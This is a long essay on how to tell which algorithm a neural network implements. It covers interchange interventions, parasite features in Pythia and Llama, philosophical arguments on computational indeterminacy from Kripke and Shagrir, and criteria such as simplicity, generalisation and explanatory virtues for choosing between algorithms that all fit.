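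The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained are a more serious exception, because no rotation can separate a symbol's position from its identity. If large language models contain similar cases, researchers who search only with linear maps would probably miss them.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers restrict the map, they assume in advance how the network encodes its variables, which is part of what they hoped to discover, but if they don't, every algorithm passes the test. A partial restriction requires balancing the map's complexity against its accuracy, and researchers haven't agreed on how to do that. Researchers who used probes had the same argument some years earlier about whether a powerful probe detects information that a network uses or merely learns the task on its own. According to Sutter and colleagues, they never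 settled it.

Simpler maps came to suffice during training, and only the linear maps' scores rose and fell with what the model could do, which might seem to favour linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can supply some of the answer. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is some reason to think the relevant features are linear.

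Requiring the map to be linear also does not reduce the number of algorithms that fit the XOR networks. A map that uses individual units is a special case of a linear map, so every algorithm that fitted those networks through individual units still fits when rotations are allowed, and others may fit too.

### Parasite features

A linear map can also match an algorithm in a misleading way. *Parasite Features* begins with a deliberately silly grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent model of English follows this rule, but one could add a unit to such a model that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

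Suppose that another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with values below 0 giving "is" and values above 0 giving "are". We can write the state of the layer as a pair of numbers, first the gender unit and then the verb direction. With "the man" as the base the state is (−1, −0.5), and with "the woman" as the source it is (1, −0.5). The verb is singular in both cases. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one new axis runs diagonally between the old ones, and replace the base's position along that axis with the source's. The source is further along the diagonal, so the replacement adds 1 to both of the original numbers:

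(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The verb direction is now above 0, and the model writes "are". The interchange appears to show that the subject's gender controls the verb, although the gender unit does not affect the model's output.

The paper calls the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always build one if the first direction separates the two kinds of input cleanly, the second steers the output reliably, and inputs of the same kind lie close together along the first direction compared with their distance from the boundary that changes the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. This can happen in real models without an idle unit, because their activations already distinguish many properties of the input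 that are irrelevant to the task.

In experiments, the researchers made gender control the verb in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotated a layer's activations and then applied any invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. This case is unlikely to fool anyone, because the algorithm already fails when nobody intervenes and the model writes "is" after "the woman".

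Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. It is the school method of addition, with a variable for whether to carry a 1 into the tens. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums like 27 + 64 right. If the model uses this method, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry variable with rotations, but the more flexible maps revealed directions in several layers that seemed to control it.

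To see what these directions did, the researchers moved the model's state to many points in the two-dimensional space the map had learned and recorded how the answer changed. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along it did not affect the answer. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement, which the model does follow. There, the same direction could both separate singular from plural subjects and change the verb.

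They then removed the two coordinates, and the model's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1 per cent on average. A model that relied on these coordinates to carry should have done much worse, though the researchers acknowledge that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They could also use the same information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying a 1 into the tens column gives no reason to expect.

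Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a related "interpretability illusion", in which one of the two directions has no effect on the output and the other is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention using such directions is not necessarily wrong and still lets people predict and control the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard's permissive view of implementation supports a similar conclusion. If control is all that implementation requires, it is hard to say what is wrong with a parasite feature, because a person who knows the map can control the output exactly as the algorithm predicts.

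*Parasite Features* instead requires the feature to represent how the model reaches its answers when nobody intervenes. This seems closer to what people mean by a network running an algorithm, and it explains why removing the coordinates is relevant evidence. But the definition of a parasite feature depends on the two directions being "causally independent", a term the paper uses informally. It gives two signs of independence. One is that the directions concern unrelated properties, such as gender and number, and the other is that moving along one direction does not shift the boundary at which the other changes the output. The first sign requires someone to judge which properties are related, which is easy for a silly rule of grammar but much harder for arithmetic. The experiments also do not show that Llama adds without carrying. It may represent the carry somewhere else or in another form,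 so the researchers can say only that these coordinates are not good evidence for it.

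## What a designer settles and training leaves open

If engineers had programmed Llama to add, researchers could look up the carry variable in the program instead of searching for it in the model's activations. They could also use the program to judge whether an internal step was a mistake. A trained network comes without such a program, which leaves open whether anything else can serve these purposes.

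### Specifications and malfunctions

Suppose a manufacturer designs a cash register to add by carrying, but a worn gear in one register fails to pass on the carry, so it shows 75 for 37 + 48 instead of 85. We could describe this register as correctly running a different procedure, which adds each column and discards the carries. We call it broken because its designers specified carrying. We would say the same if a bad batch of gears made every register of that model drop its carries, so a malfunction need not be unusual.

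A cash register with a jammed handle has failed, but it hasn't miscomputed. *Miscomputing Individualistically* points out that a machine that isn't computing at all cannot miscompute, because to miscompute is "to compute in a way that violates a computational norm". In a designed machine, the specification can supply that norm.

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a physical machine cannot by itself settle which function it computes. He sketched the argument in a footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and developed it in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains from a transcript. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", a function that gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. If every number entered is below the limit, a machine that multiplies and one that nultiplies will always give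 the same answers.

Real machines run out of memory and break down, so the claim that the first machine would multiply larger numbers too is about what it would do if it did not malfunction. According to Burgess, the most important step in Kripke's argument is that malfunctioning is not a physical property of an object. An object malfunctions only relative to a program. The register with the worn gear malfunctions if its program is to carry, but it works perfectly if its program is to add each column separately. We therefore can't discover a machine's program from what it would do without malfunctions, because we need to know the program before we can say what that is.

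The same problem arises with small numbers. A four-digit register turns 9999 + 1 into 0000. It could be doing ordinary addition and running out of digits, or it could be adding as on a clock with 10,000 hours. The designers' intentions settle which it is doing for a register from a shop, but not for one that "just fell from the sky", in Kripke's phrase.

One might answer that the machine multiplies because multiplication is the simplest function that its answers approximate. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis appeal instead to natural divisions that exist independently of people. Burgess compares these to the planes along which a crystal splits when tapped lightly in roughly the right place. On this view, a machine's answers need only come close to a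 natural function to count as attempts at it. Burgess finds this view incredible. It would also be of little use to interpretability researchers, who can detect natural divisions only by looking for simple descriptions.

Part of Kripke's problem disappears for a trained network. The file of weights specifies the network's arithmetic, so a chip that multiplies wrongly is malfunctioning relative to that file. But the file settles only what the forward pass should compute. When Llama makes one of its rare mistakes on two-digit sums, it could be running an addition algorithm that has failed, or correctly running a procedure that is not quite addition.

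Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network fits the pairwise algorithm for the same-or-different task except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. Strictly, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception, and by that algorithm's standard it makes no mistake. To say, as seems natural, that the network misrepresents the pair, we must prefer the simpler algorithm even though it describes the network less accurately. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference might be justified if the simpler algorithm is better for prediction, or if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. Training corrects outputs in this way, but only until the weights stop changing.

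### One gate, two logical functions

Kripke's argument relies on what machines do when they break down or reach their limits. In an example by the philosopher Oron Shagrir, the machine works perfectly and we know its response to every input. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To treat it as a logic gate, we have to turn three ranges into two values:

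| Inputs | Output | Middle read as 0 | Middle read as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If we read the middle voltage as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we read the middle voltage as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Unlike the mapping for Putnam's stone, each reading groups neighbouring voltages and holds for every possible input.

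Larger devices built from such gates can be ambiguous too. Shagrir combines this gate with another, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we read middle as 0, the two gates are AND and XOR, which together add two binary digits. XOR gives the units digit and AND gives the carry. If we read middle as 1, both gates are OR gates, so the device does not add and has no carry.

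A gate with only two ranges can be ambiguous too. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe one whose output is high only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if high means true, and OR if low means true. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish ambiguity about how to group physical states from a second kind, which in this example is about what value each group stands for. The small XOR networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had both kinds of ambiguity, since researchers could swap 0 and 1 or choose where to divide a unit's activations.

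Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves some functions, such as NOT, unchanged. This is true of four of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, but only one in 65,536 functions of five inputs. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf use such counts to argue that ambiguity does not go away as systems get larger. But the counts weight all possible functions equally, and the functions that brains or networks compute are hardly a random sample.

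The problem also extends beyond logic gates. A device that adds its two inputs can be said to multiply if the inputs are logarithms. Given 2 and 3, it outputs 5, but if these are the base-10 logarithms of 100, 1,000 and 100,000, it has multiplied. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf find a real case in a neurone that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues considered whether this neurone adds or multiplies signals about an object's size and speed, and their recordings ruled out addition. The neurone seems to take approximate logarithms of its inputs, add them, and then exponentiate the result. The recordings therefore settled whether the neurone as a whole adds or multiplies, but the middle step, where the signals meet, can still be read as either.

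Language models do something similar at their output. The last step turns each word's score into a probability by raising *e* to that score and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Adding two contributions to a score therefore multiplies two factors in the probability. Interpretability researchers who say that a model recalls a capital city by adding up scores could equally say that it multiplies degrees of support.

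### What might decide between the readings

Shagrir's own answer is that the content of the states determines which function the gate computes. If low and middle voltages stand for apples and high voltages stand for oranges, the gate computes AND. If middle and high voltages both stand for oranges, it computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with red and green would not change the function, which depends only on which voltages have the same content. When inputs and outputs don't determine the function, he looks at the content of internal states.

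Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo reject the choice. They hold that the gate's computational identity is its full three-way behaviour, and that AND and OR are further descriptions. Shagrir replies that this makes it too hard for two systems to perform the same computation. A sensor with two voltage ranges and a sensor with three could never be computationally equivalent, even if both did their job by computing AND. If someone then discovered that one of them also responded differently to 1 volt and 2 volts, it would count as a different computer again. This objection is serious for neural networks, because two networks with different weights almost always differ in some detail of their responses. If every detail counted, they would have no algorithm in common, and a finding about one would not transfer to the other.

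Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that something outside a gate can help determine what it computes, but he thinks this is the gate's function in a larger mechanism, not its content. In an organism, he looks no further than the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, argue that it is sometimes necessary to look further. In their example, a circuit with three output ranges controls a robotic arm. A low output moves the arm by less than 45 degrees, a middle output by 45 to 90 degrees, and a high output by more than 90. If 45 degrees is enough to count as movement, the circuit computes OR. If the threshold is 90, it computes AND, although the voltages and angles are the same. Piccinini can say that the circuit's real task is the one that uses all three ranges. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf look instead to what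 the arm's movement is for. If the arm is there to press a button that it reaches at 45 degrees, a middle output is enough, and the circuit computes OR.

It isn't clear that content and function are competing here. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects a gate to pressure sensors on the left and right of a robotic hand. If high voltages mean pressure, the gate computes OR, signaling pressure on either side. If low voltages mean pressure, the same gate computes AND, signaling pressure on both sides. Frances Egan, whose book he was discussing, answered in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant facts are causal, such as how a difference in voltage at the sensors affects the device. Both look at how the gate is connected to its surroundings, but they disagree about whether those connections count as meaning.

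Fresco, Copeland and Wolf say that nothing removes the ambiguity from the part itself. Other parts of the locust's neurone "tap off" multiplication from the place where the signals meet, but that place still performs both operations, and another part could use the addition at the same time. If the surrounding parts are ambiguous too, we may only be able to say that one part computes AND relative to another part's computing OR. They see this ambiguity as useful, because a brain could use one structure for several purposes.

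### Between the input and the output

People have already settled what a trained network's inputs and outputs mean. In the symmetry network, the researchers decided that an active output unit means "symmetrical" when they chose the desired outputs. If they had chosen the opposite, every answer produced with the same weights would have been wrong. In a language model, a fixed table links every input and output code to a piece of text. Accounts that appeal to something outside the gate can therefore all agree on what such a network computes from end to end.

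The training data don't directly specify what happens between input and output. Shagrir would use the content of the hidden activations to choose the algorithm. But Geiger and colleagues hold that intermediate states get their content largely from their causal role in an algorithm. Combining the two views is circular, because we would already need the algorithm to assign the content we use to choose it.

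One way out is to look at how the rest of the network responds to an activation. Take a network that computes XOR from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with these units:

h = x₁ + x₂

p = ReLU(h − 1)

q = ReLU(1 − h)

y = 1 − p − q

The first unit, h, is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on. As with Shagrir's gate, we could group 1 with 0 or with 2. Neither grouping is right by itself, because the later units use both. The unit p is active only when h is 2, so it separates "both on" from the rest, while q is active only when h is 0, so it separates "neither on" from the rest. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf imagined the same situation in the brain, with two later parts taking different things from the same earlier part. As with the earlier XOR networks, a variable that can be 0, 1 or 2 avoids the choice.

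This supports Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo on what the unit does. Shagrir's objection about equivalence is much weaker if we also allow descriptions of different grain. Two networks can then share an algorithm at one grain and differ at a finer one. We then have to choose a grain, but that is less troubling than having no fact about which of two incompatible algorithms is correct. Some ambiguity remains, because we can still swap the names of a hidden variable's values, or regroup a weighted sum as we did with the symmetry network.

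### Whether training can replace the designer

Kripke's argument allows for purposes that don't come from a designer. In selected-effects theories of function, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped to develop, purposes come from history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. According to these theories, pumping is its function because animals have hearts today partly as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A heart that stops pumping is therefore malfunctioning even if nobody designed it. Burgess disagrees and thinks that after Darwin we can say what a heart does but not what it is for.

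If such theories are right about hearts, they should apply to trained networks too. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so the final weights result partly from how earlier weights affected the outputs. This is a reason to say that the symmetry network is for detecting symmetry, and that it would be malfunctioning if it accepted an asymmetrical pattern. Coelho Mollo's *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* raises the general worry that such functions depend on a system's physical properties, while a computation should not. The worry seems weaker for a network in software, where training acts on numbers that could be stored in any physical medium.

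Inferring a particular algorithm from the history of training is much harder. The basic loss depends only on the outputs, so it cannot favour one of two weight settings that produce the same outputs on every training example. Suppose one setting makes a network sort by insertion and the other makes it sort by merging. An animal using the slower method would spend more time and energy, but a network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic in every forward pass whatever its weights are, so ordinary training does not reward the faster method.

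Training can still favour one procedure over another in some circumstances:

- **The answers are the same but the outputs differ.** A language model is usually trained with a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next word. A procedure that gives the right word a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, although both make that word the most likely.
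- **The programmer penalises large weights.** Suppose a unit needs twice the value of some quantity, and two earlier units both carry it. One connection with a weight of 2 has a squared weight of 4, while two connections with weights of 1 have squared weights that add up to only 2. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours using both copies.
- **The programmer disturbs the network during training.** In dropout, a common technique, the computer switches off randomly chosen units. A procedure that keeps an important quantity in a single unit then fails whenever that unit is off, so training favours procedures with backups.
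- **The loss includes internal activations.** Researchers can penalise a network when an interchange intervention does not have the effect that their chosen algorithm predicts.

Training selects for a specified algorithm only when the loss includes internal activations, and then only because a designer has put the algorithm into the loss. In the other cases, it selects for confidence, small weights or resistance to damage, and any procedure with the same advantage would do as well. The penalty on weights even makes a single answer less likely, since it can encourage the duplicated parts that make several mappings fit.

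The starting weights also influence which procedure a network learns. They may explain why a network sorts by insertion, but they give us no reason to say that it is supposed to sort that way. Similarly, a heart's position in the chest has a history, but that doesn't make the position one of the heart's functions.

Even where training did favour a component, it would leave open how to describe the component's function. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf note that contracting, pumping blood and distributing oxygen are all functions of the heart, some more distant than others. Similarly, if training had produced the small XOR network, we could correctly describe the function of unit h as adding two inputs, helping to separate one active input from none or two, or lowering the loss. None of these descriptions determines whether to label the value 1 as "not both" or as "at least one".

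### Networks with a known program

Researchers can avoid the problem of a missing specification by building networks from programs. In *Tracr* (2023), David Lindner and colleagues presented a compiler that turns programs in a simple language called RASP into transformer weights. The compiler gives each of the program's variables its own directions in the network's activations. Researchers can then test an interpretability method on the network and check the result against the program.

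Compiled networks are much easier to interpret than trained ones because most of their weights are zero and each unit serves only one purpose. Lindner and colleagues also used gradient descent to compress some of them into fewer dimensions. In a compressed sorting network, the variable for an item's new position seemed to have changed from one dimension per position to a single number. The network still sorted well, but it no longer stored this variable as the compiler had encoded it, so someone who knows the original program may not know the one the network runs after training.

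*InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, offers more realistic test cases. They trained transformers to respond to interchange interventions as a known program would, and to keep units outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. Sun and Toneva's congruity score could distinguish algorithms in similar networks, but it does not identify them. Methods that search for circuits return a set of components, but even exactly the right set could leave open what the components compute.

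The hand-built network for the same-or-different task fits a rival to the algorithm its designers intended. They meant B₁ and B₂ to record whether the items in each pair are the same, but we can also read B₁ and B₂ as recording whether the items are different. The last rule doesn't change, because the answer is still yes exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. This second algorithm passes every interchange that the first one passes. The designers' intention gives us a reason to prefer their labels, but the network would be the same if they had intended the others.

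The intended algorithm also leaves out how the network compares B₁ with B₂. The network could count the mismatched pairs and answer yes unless there is exactly one. It could also subtract one pair's result from the other's and answer yes if the difference is zero. Both quantities are present in the second hidden layer, where two units carry the difference and two carry the results that make up the count. The 16 inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and we can work out how often each proposal agrees with the network:

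| Proposed variable | Whole layer swapped | Only the variable's two units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mismatched pairs | 256 of 256 | 160 of 256 |
| Difference between the two results | 256 of 256 | 224 of 256 |

Swapping the whole layer is a weak test because it transfers everything that the output depends on. When we swap only the two units that carry each quantity, both proposals fail, because the formula for the output uses the difference and the count together. For example, if both pairs match and we import a count of 1, the counting algorithm outputs no, but the network still outputs yes because the difference is still 0. The interventions ruled out both proposals, which the designers' account of the algorithm did not address.

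## Criteria for choosing between algorithms that all fit

In the hand-built network, a narrow intervention ruled out two proposed algorithms that had passed a broader one. Researchers can't always find an intervention that separates the candidates, and they may have tested the network on only a small share of its possible inputs, so they sometimes need other grounds for choosing.

A small example shows what these grounds can do. It is the XOR network from the last section with three more inputs, so that five switches are each off (0) or on (1):

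h = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

p = ReLU(h − 1)

q = ReLU(1 − h)

y = 1 − p − q

The network answers yes if y is above 0.5. Suppose training on the 16 patterns with at most two switches on produced these weights. Two algorithms fit, and both count the switches that are on. One then answers yes if the count is exactly one, and the other if the count is odd.

| Switches on | Patterns | "Exactly one" | "Odd" | y | Network |
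|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | No | 0 | No |
| 1 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | No | No | 0 | No |
| 3 (untrained) | 10 | No | Yes | −1 | No |
| 4 (untrained) | 5 | No | No | −2 | No |
| 5 (untrained) | 1 | No | Yes | −3 | No |

Interchange interventions on the training patterns cannot distinguish the two algorithms. If we align the count with h and swap it between any two of these patterns, the count is still 0, 1 or 2, so both algorithms have an IIA of 1 over all 256 combinations. The algorithms' outputs differ on 11 of the 16 untrained patterns.

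### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should help with prediction, because researchers see only a sample of a system's behavior and usually want to know what it will do with other inputs or after further training. An algorithm that helps them predict this explains more than one that only fits the sample.

Their example is a child who has solved the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing the relations within the two pairs, she should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the first test did not show a general grasp of sameness, and the internal state she used represents at most sameness within a limited domain.

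The equivalent test for the switch network is to turn on three switches. The network outputs "no", which rules out the odd algorithm as a general description. If its trainers had wanted it to detect odd numbers, the exactly-one algorithm would also predict that the network is wrong on the ten patterns with three switches on and the one with all five, but right on those with four. An algorithm that only restated the trainers' goal would predict no mistakes.

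There is some evidence that this works in language models. Geiger and colleagues cite research by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables and then predicted how well models would do on variants of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

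An alignment map can fail this test even if the algorithm is good. Researchers fit the map to particular inputs, and it may pick out the variable only on those inputs. Geiger and colleagues expect a map to carry over to new inputs when it uses "vehicles native to how the system works". This is plausible but hard to apply in advance, because the best sign that a vehicle is native is that the map carries over.

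Testing on new inputs cannot distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers, such as insertion sort and mergesort. A network might also use one procedure for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones, so an algorithm that fails to predict the network's answers on unfamiliar inputs could still be right about the familiar ones.

Geiger and colleagues raise a puzzle about a network that almost follows a simple algorithm. Suppose training stopped early, leaving switches 2 and 5 with weights of 0.7 instead of 1. When only those two are on, h is 1.4 and y is 0.6, so the network wrongly answers yes. It answers the other 31 patterns as before. The exactly-one algorithm now matches the network on all but one pattern, while "exactly one, or just switches 2 and 5" matches it on all 32.

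The less accurate algorithm may still be the better guide. Further training on the same patterns would push both weights towards 1 and remove the mistake. The exactly-one algorithm would then describe the network perfectly, and the algorithm with the exception would be wrong. That algorithm also does not explain why the exception involves those two switches, which are the only pair whose weights total less than 1.5. Someone who must guarantee what the network does today has to know about the exception, but can learn more about it from the weights than from an algorithm that includes it. Geiger and colleagues leave open when an approximation explains better than a more accurate account, and note that philosophers of science have long asked the same question.

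### Simplicity

An explanation of a network consists of an algorithm and a map, and either can be long. If we also count the cases the algorithm gets wrong, we have

total length = length of algorithm + length of map + length of list of exceptions

This is a form of minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that lets us write the data down most briefly.

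Counting the map's length rules out the lookup tables that Sutter and colleagues used to prove that any algorithm can fit. Such a table needs entries for 16 × 15 = 240 mixed states for the 16 training patterns, and for 999,000 with a thousand inputs. The rule "the count is h" stays the same length however many inputs there are.

Total length is less helpful with the puzzle about exceptions. Picking out one pattern from 32 takes 5 bits, whether we write the exception into the algorithm or list it separately. Since the total is about the same either way, we can't use it to decide which version to call the algorithm.

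An algorithm's length also depends on the language we write it in. If XOR is a single step, the odd algorithm needs only four steps, since x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ XOR x₄ XOR x₅ is 1 exactly when an odd number of switches are on. The exactly-one algorithm needs more. If the steps are instead units like p and q, which take h as input and each bend the output at one point, the odd algorithm is the longer one. It needs at least four such units, because its answer has to switch between 0 and 1 five times as the count rises from 0 to 5, and the network has only two. The second language seems right for asking what this network runs, but we need to know something about the network to choose it.

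*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its length in bits given some background theory, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The measures can rank explanations differently because parsimony, for instance, counts a very complicated object as one entity, the same as a simple one. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the choice of measure matters in practice for sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually prefer an autoencoder that uses few features at a time, which is a form of parsimony, but measuring description length instead avoided unwanted splitting of features and made the explanation in terms of features unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure for interpretability in general as an open question.

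*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* finds that preferring the smallest circuit is not enough to choose between explanations, and asks whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit. One extra unit would be a weak reason, but a difference of 999,000 table entries is a much better one. Simplicity is therefore more useful for rejecting absurd explanations than for choosing between two that are nearly the same length.

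Geiger and colleagues suggest that shorter explanations may be more likely to be true because a good learner and a person describing the task may rely on the same regularities, since a solution that captures them is both short and likely to generalise. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that neural networks learn in a way consistent with compression. This is a reason to try short algorithms first, but a weaker reason to accept one, because a trained network may contain leftovers and exceptions that no short algorithm includes.

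### Explanatory virtues

Simplicity is one of about a dozen properties that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory virtues. They draw these virtues from philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper, and from the physicist David Deutsch. They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, whereas researchers may value other properties for other reasons. They wanted a systematic way to choose between explanations because two research teams had proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, and both seemed valid.

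They define accuracy as the probability that an explanation assigns to the data people used to construct it, and fruitfulness as the probability that it assigns to data they did not yet have. So far, fruitfulness means the same thing as generalization. The two switch algorithms are equally accurate on the training patterns, but the exactly-one algorithm is far more fruitful.

Being hard to vary is a more distinctive virtue. An explanation E has it if no small edit would increase

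hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc is accuracy and k is a measure of complexity. The idea is to penalise people who rescue an explanation by adding special cases. We can apply it to the network with one mistake, taking all 32 patterns as the data and measuring everything in bits. An explanation that claimed certainty would have an accuracy of zero after a single failure, so we have to let the exactly-one algorithm be wrong with some small probability on each pattern. If that probability is 1 per cent, writing in the exception raises the first term by log₂(0.99/0.01), or 6.6 bits. If the exception costs just the 5 bits that identify the pattern, the edit is worth making. But if we allow a 5 per cent chance of error, the gain is only 4.2 bits, and we should leave the exception out. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide how much error to tolerate.

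Unification is an explanation's ability to account for several observations together. If the switch network had a second output that came on when at least three switches were on, a count of the switches that were on could explain both outputs, but a variable that recorded only whether that count was odd or even could not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that research on circuits neglects unification because most studies treat one behaviour at a time. They cite induction heads, the attention heads at the centre of the induction circuit, as an exception because there is evidence that models reuse them for many tasks.

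Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method takes several virtues into account. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, then judge the explanation by how high the figure is and how much computation it takes to check the proof. Without an explanation, proving the switch network's accuracy means running all 32 patterns. If only the number of switches that are on matters, six cases are enough. With 20 switches, the same explanation would reduce 1,048,576 cases to 21. Jason Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. However, a proof covers only the inputs chosen for it. For the training patterns, both switch algorithms give the same three cases and the same guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that nobody yet knows how to get informative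 guarantees for much larger models.

The virtues can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow researchers to weigh them according to their goals. This is sensible for choosing a useful explanation, but it fits poorly with the claim that the virtues indicate truth, since researchers' goals do not affect what a network does. They cite the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the general argument that such virtues indicate truth in science. Whether that argument extends to trained networks depends on what training tends to produce. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the same two researchers, concedes that some models may have memorised answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A simple, unified explanation of such a network would probably be false.

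### Independent evidence

Another approach is to check whether different kinds of evidence support the same algorithm. Vilas and colleagues give an example from speech research, where scientists had long supposed that the brain must divide the stream of sound into segments. To learn how it does this, they found it useful to ignore the wiring of individual circuits and study the rhythmic activity of large groups of neurons. A good match between the theory and the account of brain activity supports both, because the two could have failed to match.

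*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence can establish. It argues that every result depends on how researchers measured it. For example, the outcome of activation patching can change with how they alter the input and which score they use. The paper then separates five questions that people often treat as one: whether a single unit, a circuit or a larger population is the right thing to study; whether the network uses the information that researchers found in it; what a component does, beyond having some effect; how the components depend on one another; and what stays the same under other conditions, including in separately trained networks.

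The most relevant question for choosing an algorithm is what each component does, because the result of one intervention can fit several answers. In the switch network, deleting p makes the network output yes for every pattern with two switches on. This shows that p matters, but we would expect the same result whether p detected "more than one on" or "an even number on, other than zero". We can distinguish these accounts by turning on three switches and reading p, which should be active under the first account and inactive under the second. Its value is 2, which fits the first.

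The rest of a system can also respond to an intervention in misleading ways. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which briefly silencing a brain region that zebra finches use for song disrupted singing at once, but birds recovered after permanent damage to the region. The immediate effect came partly from the disturbance to other circuits. In language models, later components can partly make up for a deleted attention head. Combining interventions can help, as an experiment on mice shows. Activity on both sides of one brain area predicts a mouse's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to act. Together, the results suggested that either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which neither result would have shown alone.

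Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they would all miss the same error. On the 16 training patterns, the network's answers fit the odd algorithm, a probe can recover from h whether the count is odd, and every interchange succeeds. All three results depend on the count never exceeding two. The weights are better evidence against the odd algorithm because they apply to every input. Before counting results as independent, researchers should ask whether one mistaken assumption could have produced them all.

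### Realists, pluralists and pragmatists

Researchers could agree to use all these criteria and still disagree about what they show. Realists, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi in *A Mathematical Philosophy*, treat them as signs of the algorithm the network really runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a generalising network already contains an explanation, which they call an "ur-explanation", and that interpretability researchers are trying to uncover it.

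Their best argument adapts Putnam's argument for believing scientific theories. If a theory were far from the truth, its successful new predictions would be a miracle. Similarly, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, including under interventions, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the network worked quite differently.

The strength of this argument depends on how risky the predictions were. The exactly-one algorithm gets all 16 untrained patterns right, but the answer to each is no, so always guessing no would have done as well. Predicting that y would fall to −1, −2 and −3 would have been much riskier. The argument also gives little support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that the ur-explanation is unique. The odd algorithm succeeds as well as its rival on the training patterns, and this is no miracle, because the two agree there.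 *A Mathematical Philosophy* itself says that the best explanation depends on what people already understand and what they want to do. Realists can accept this if they mean that the network's structure is fixed and people choose how much of it to describe.

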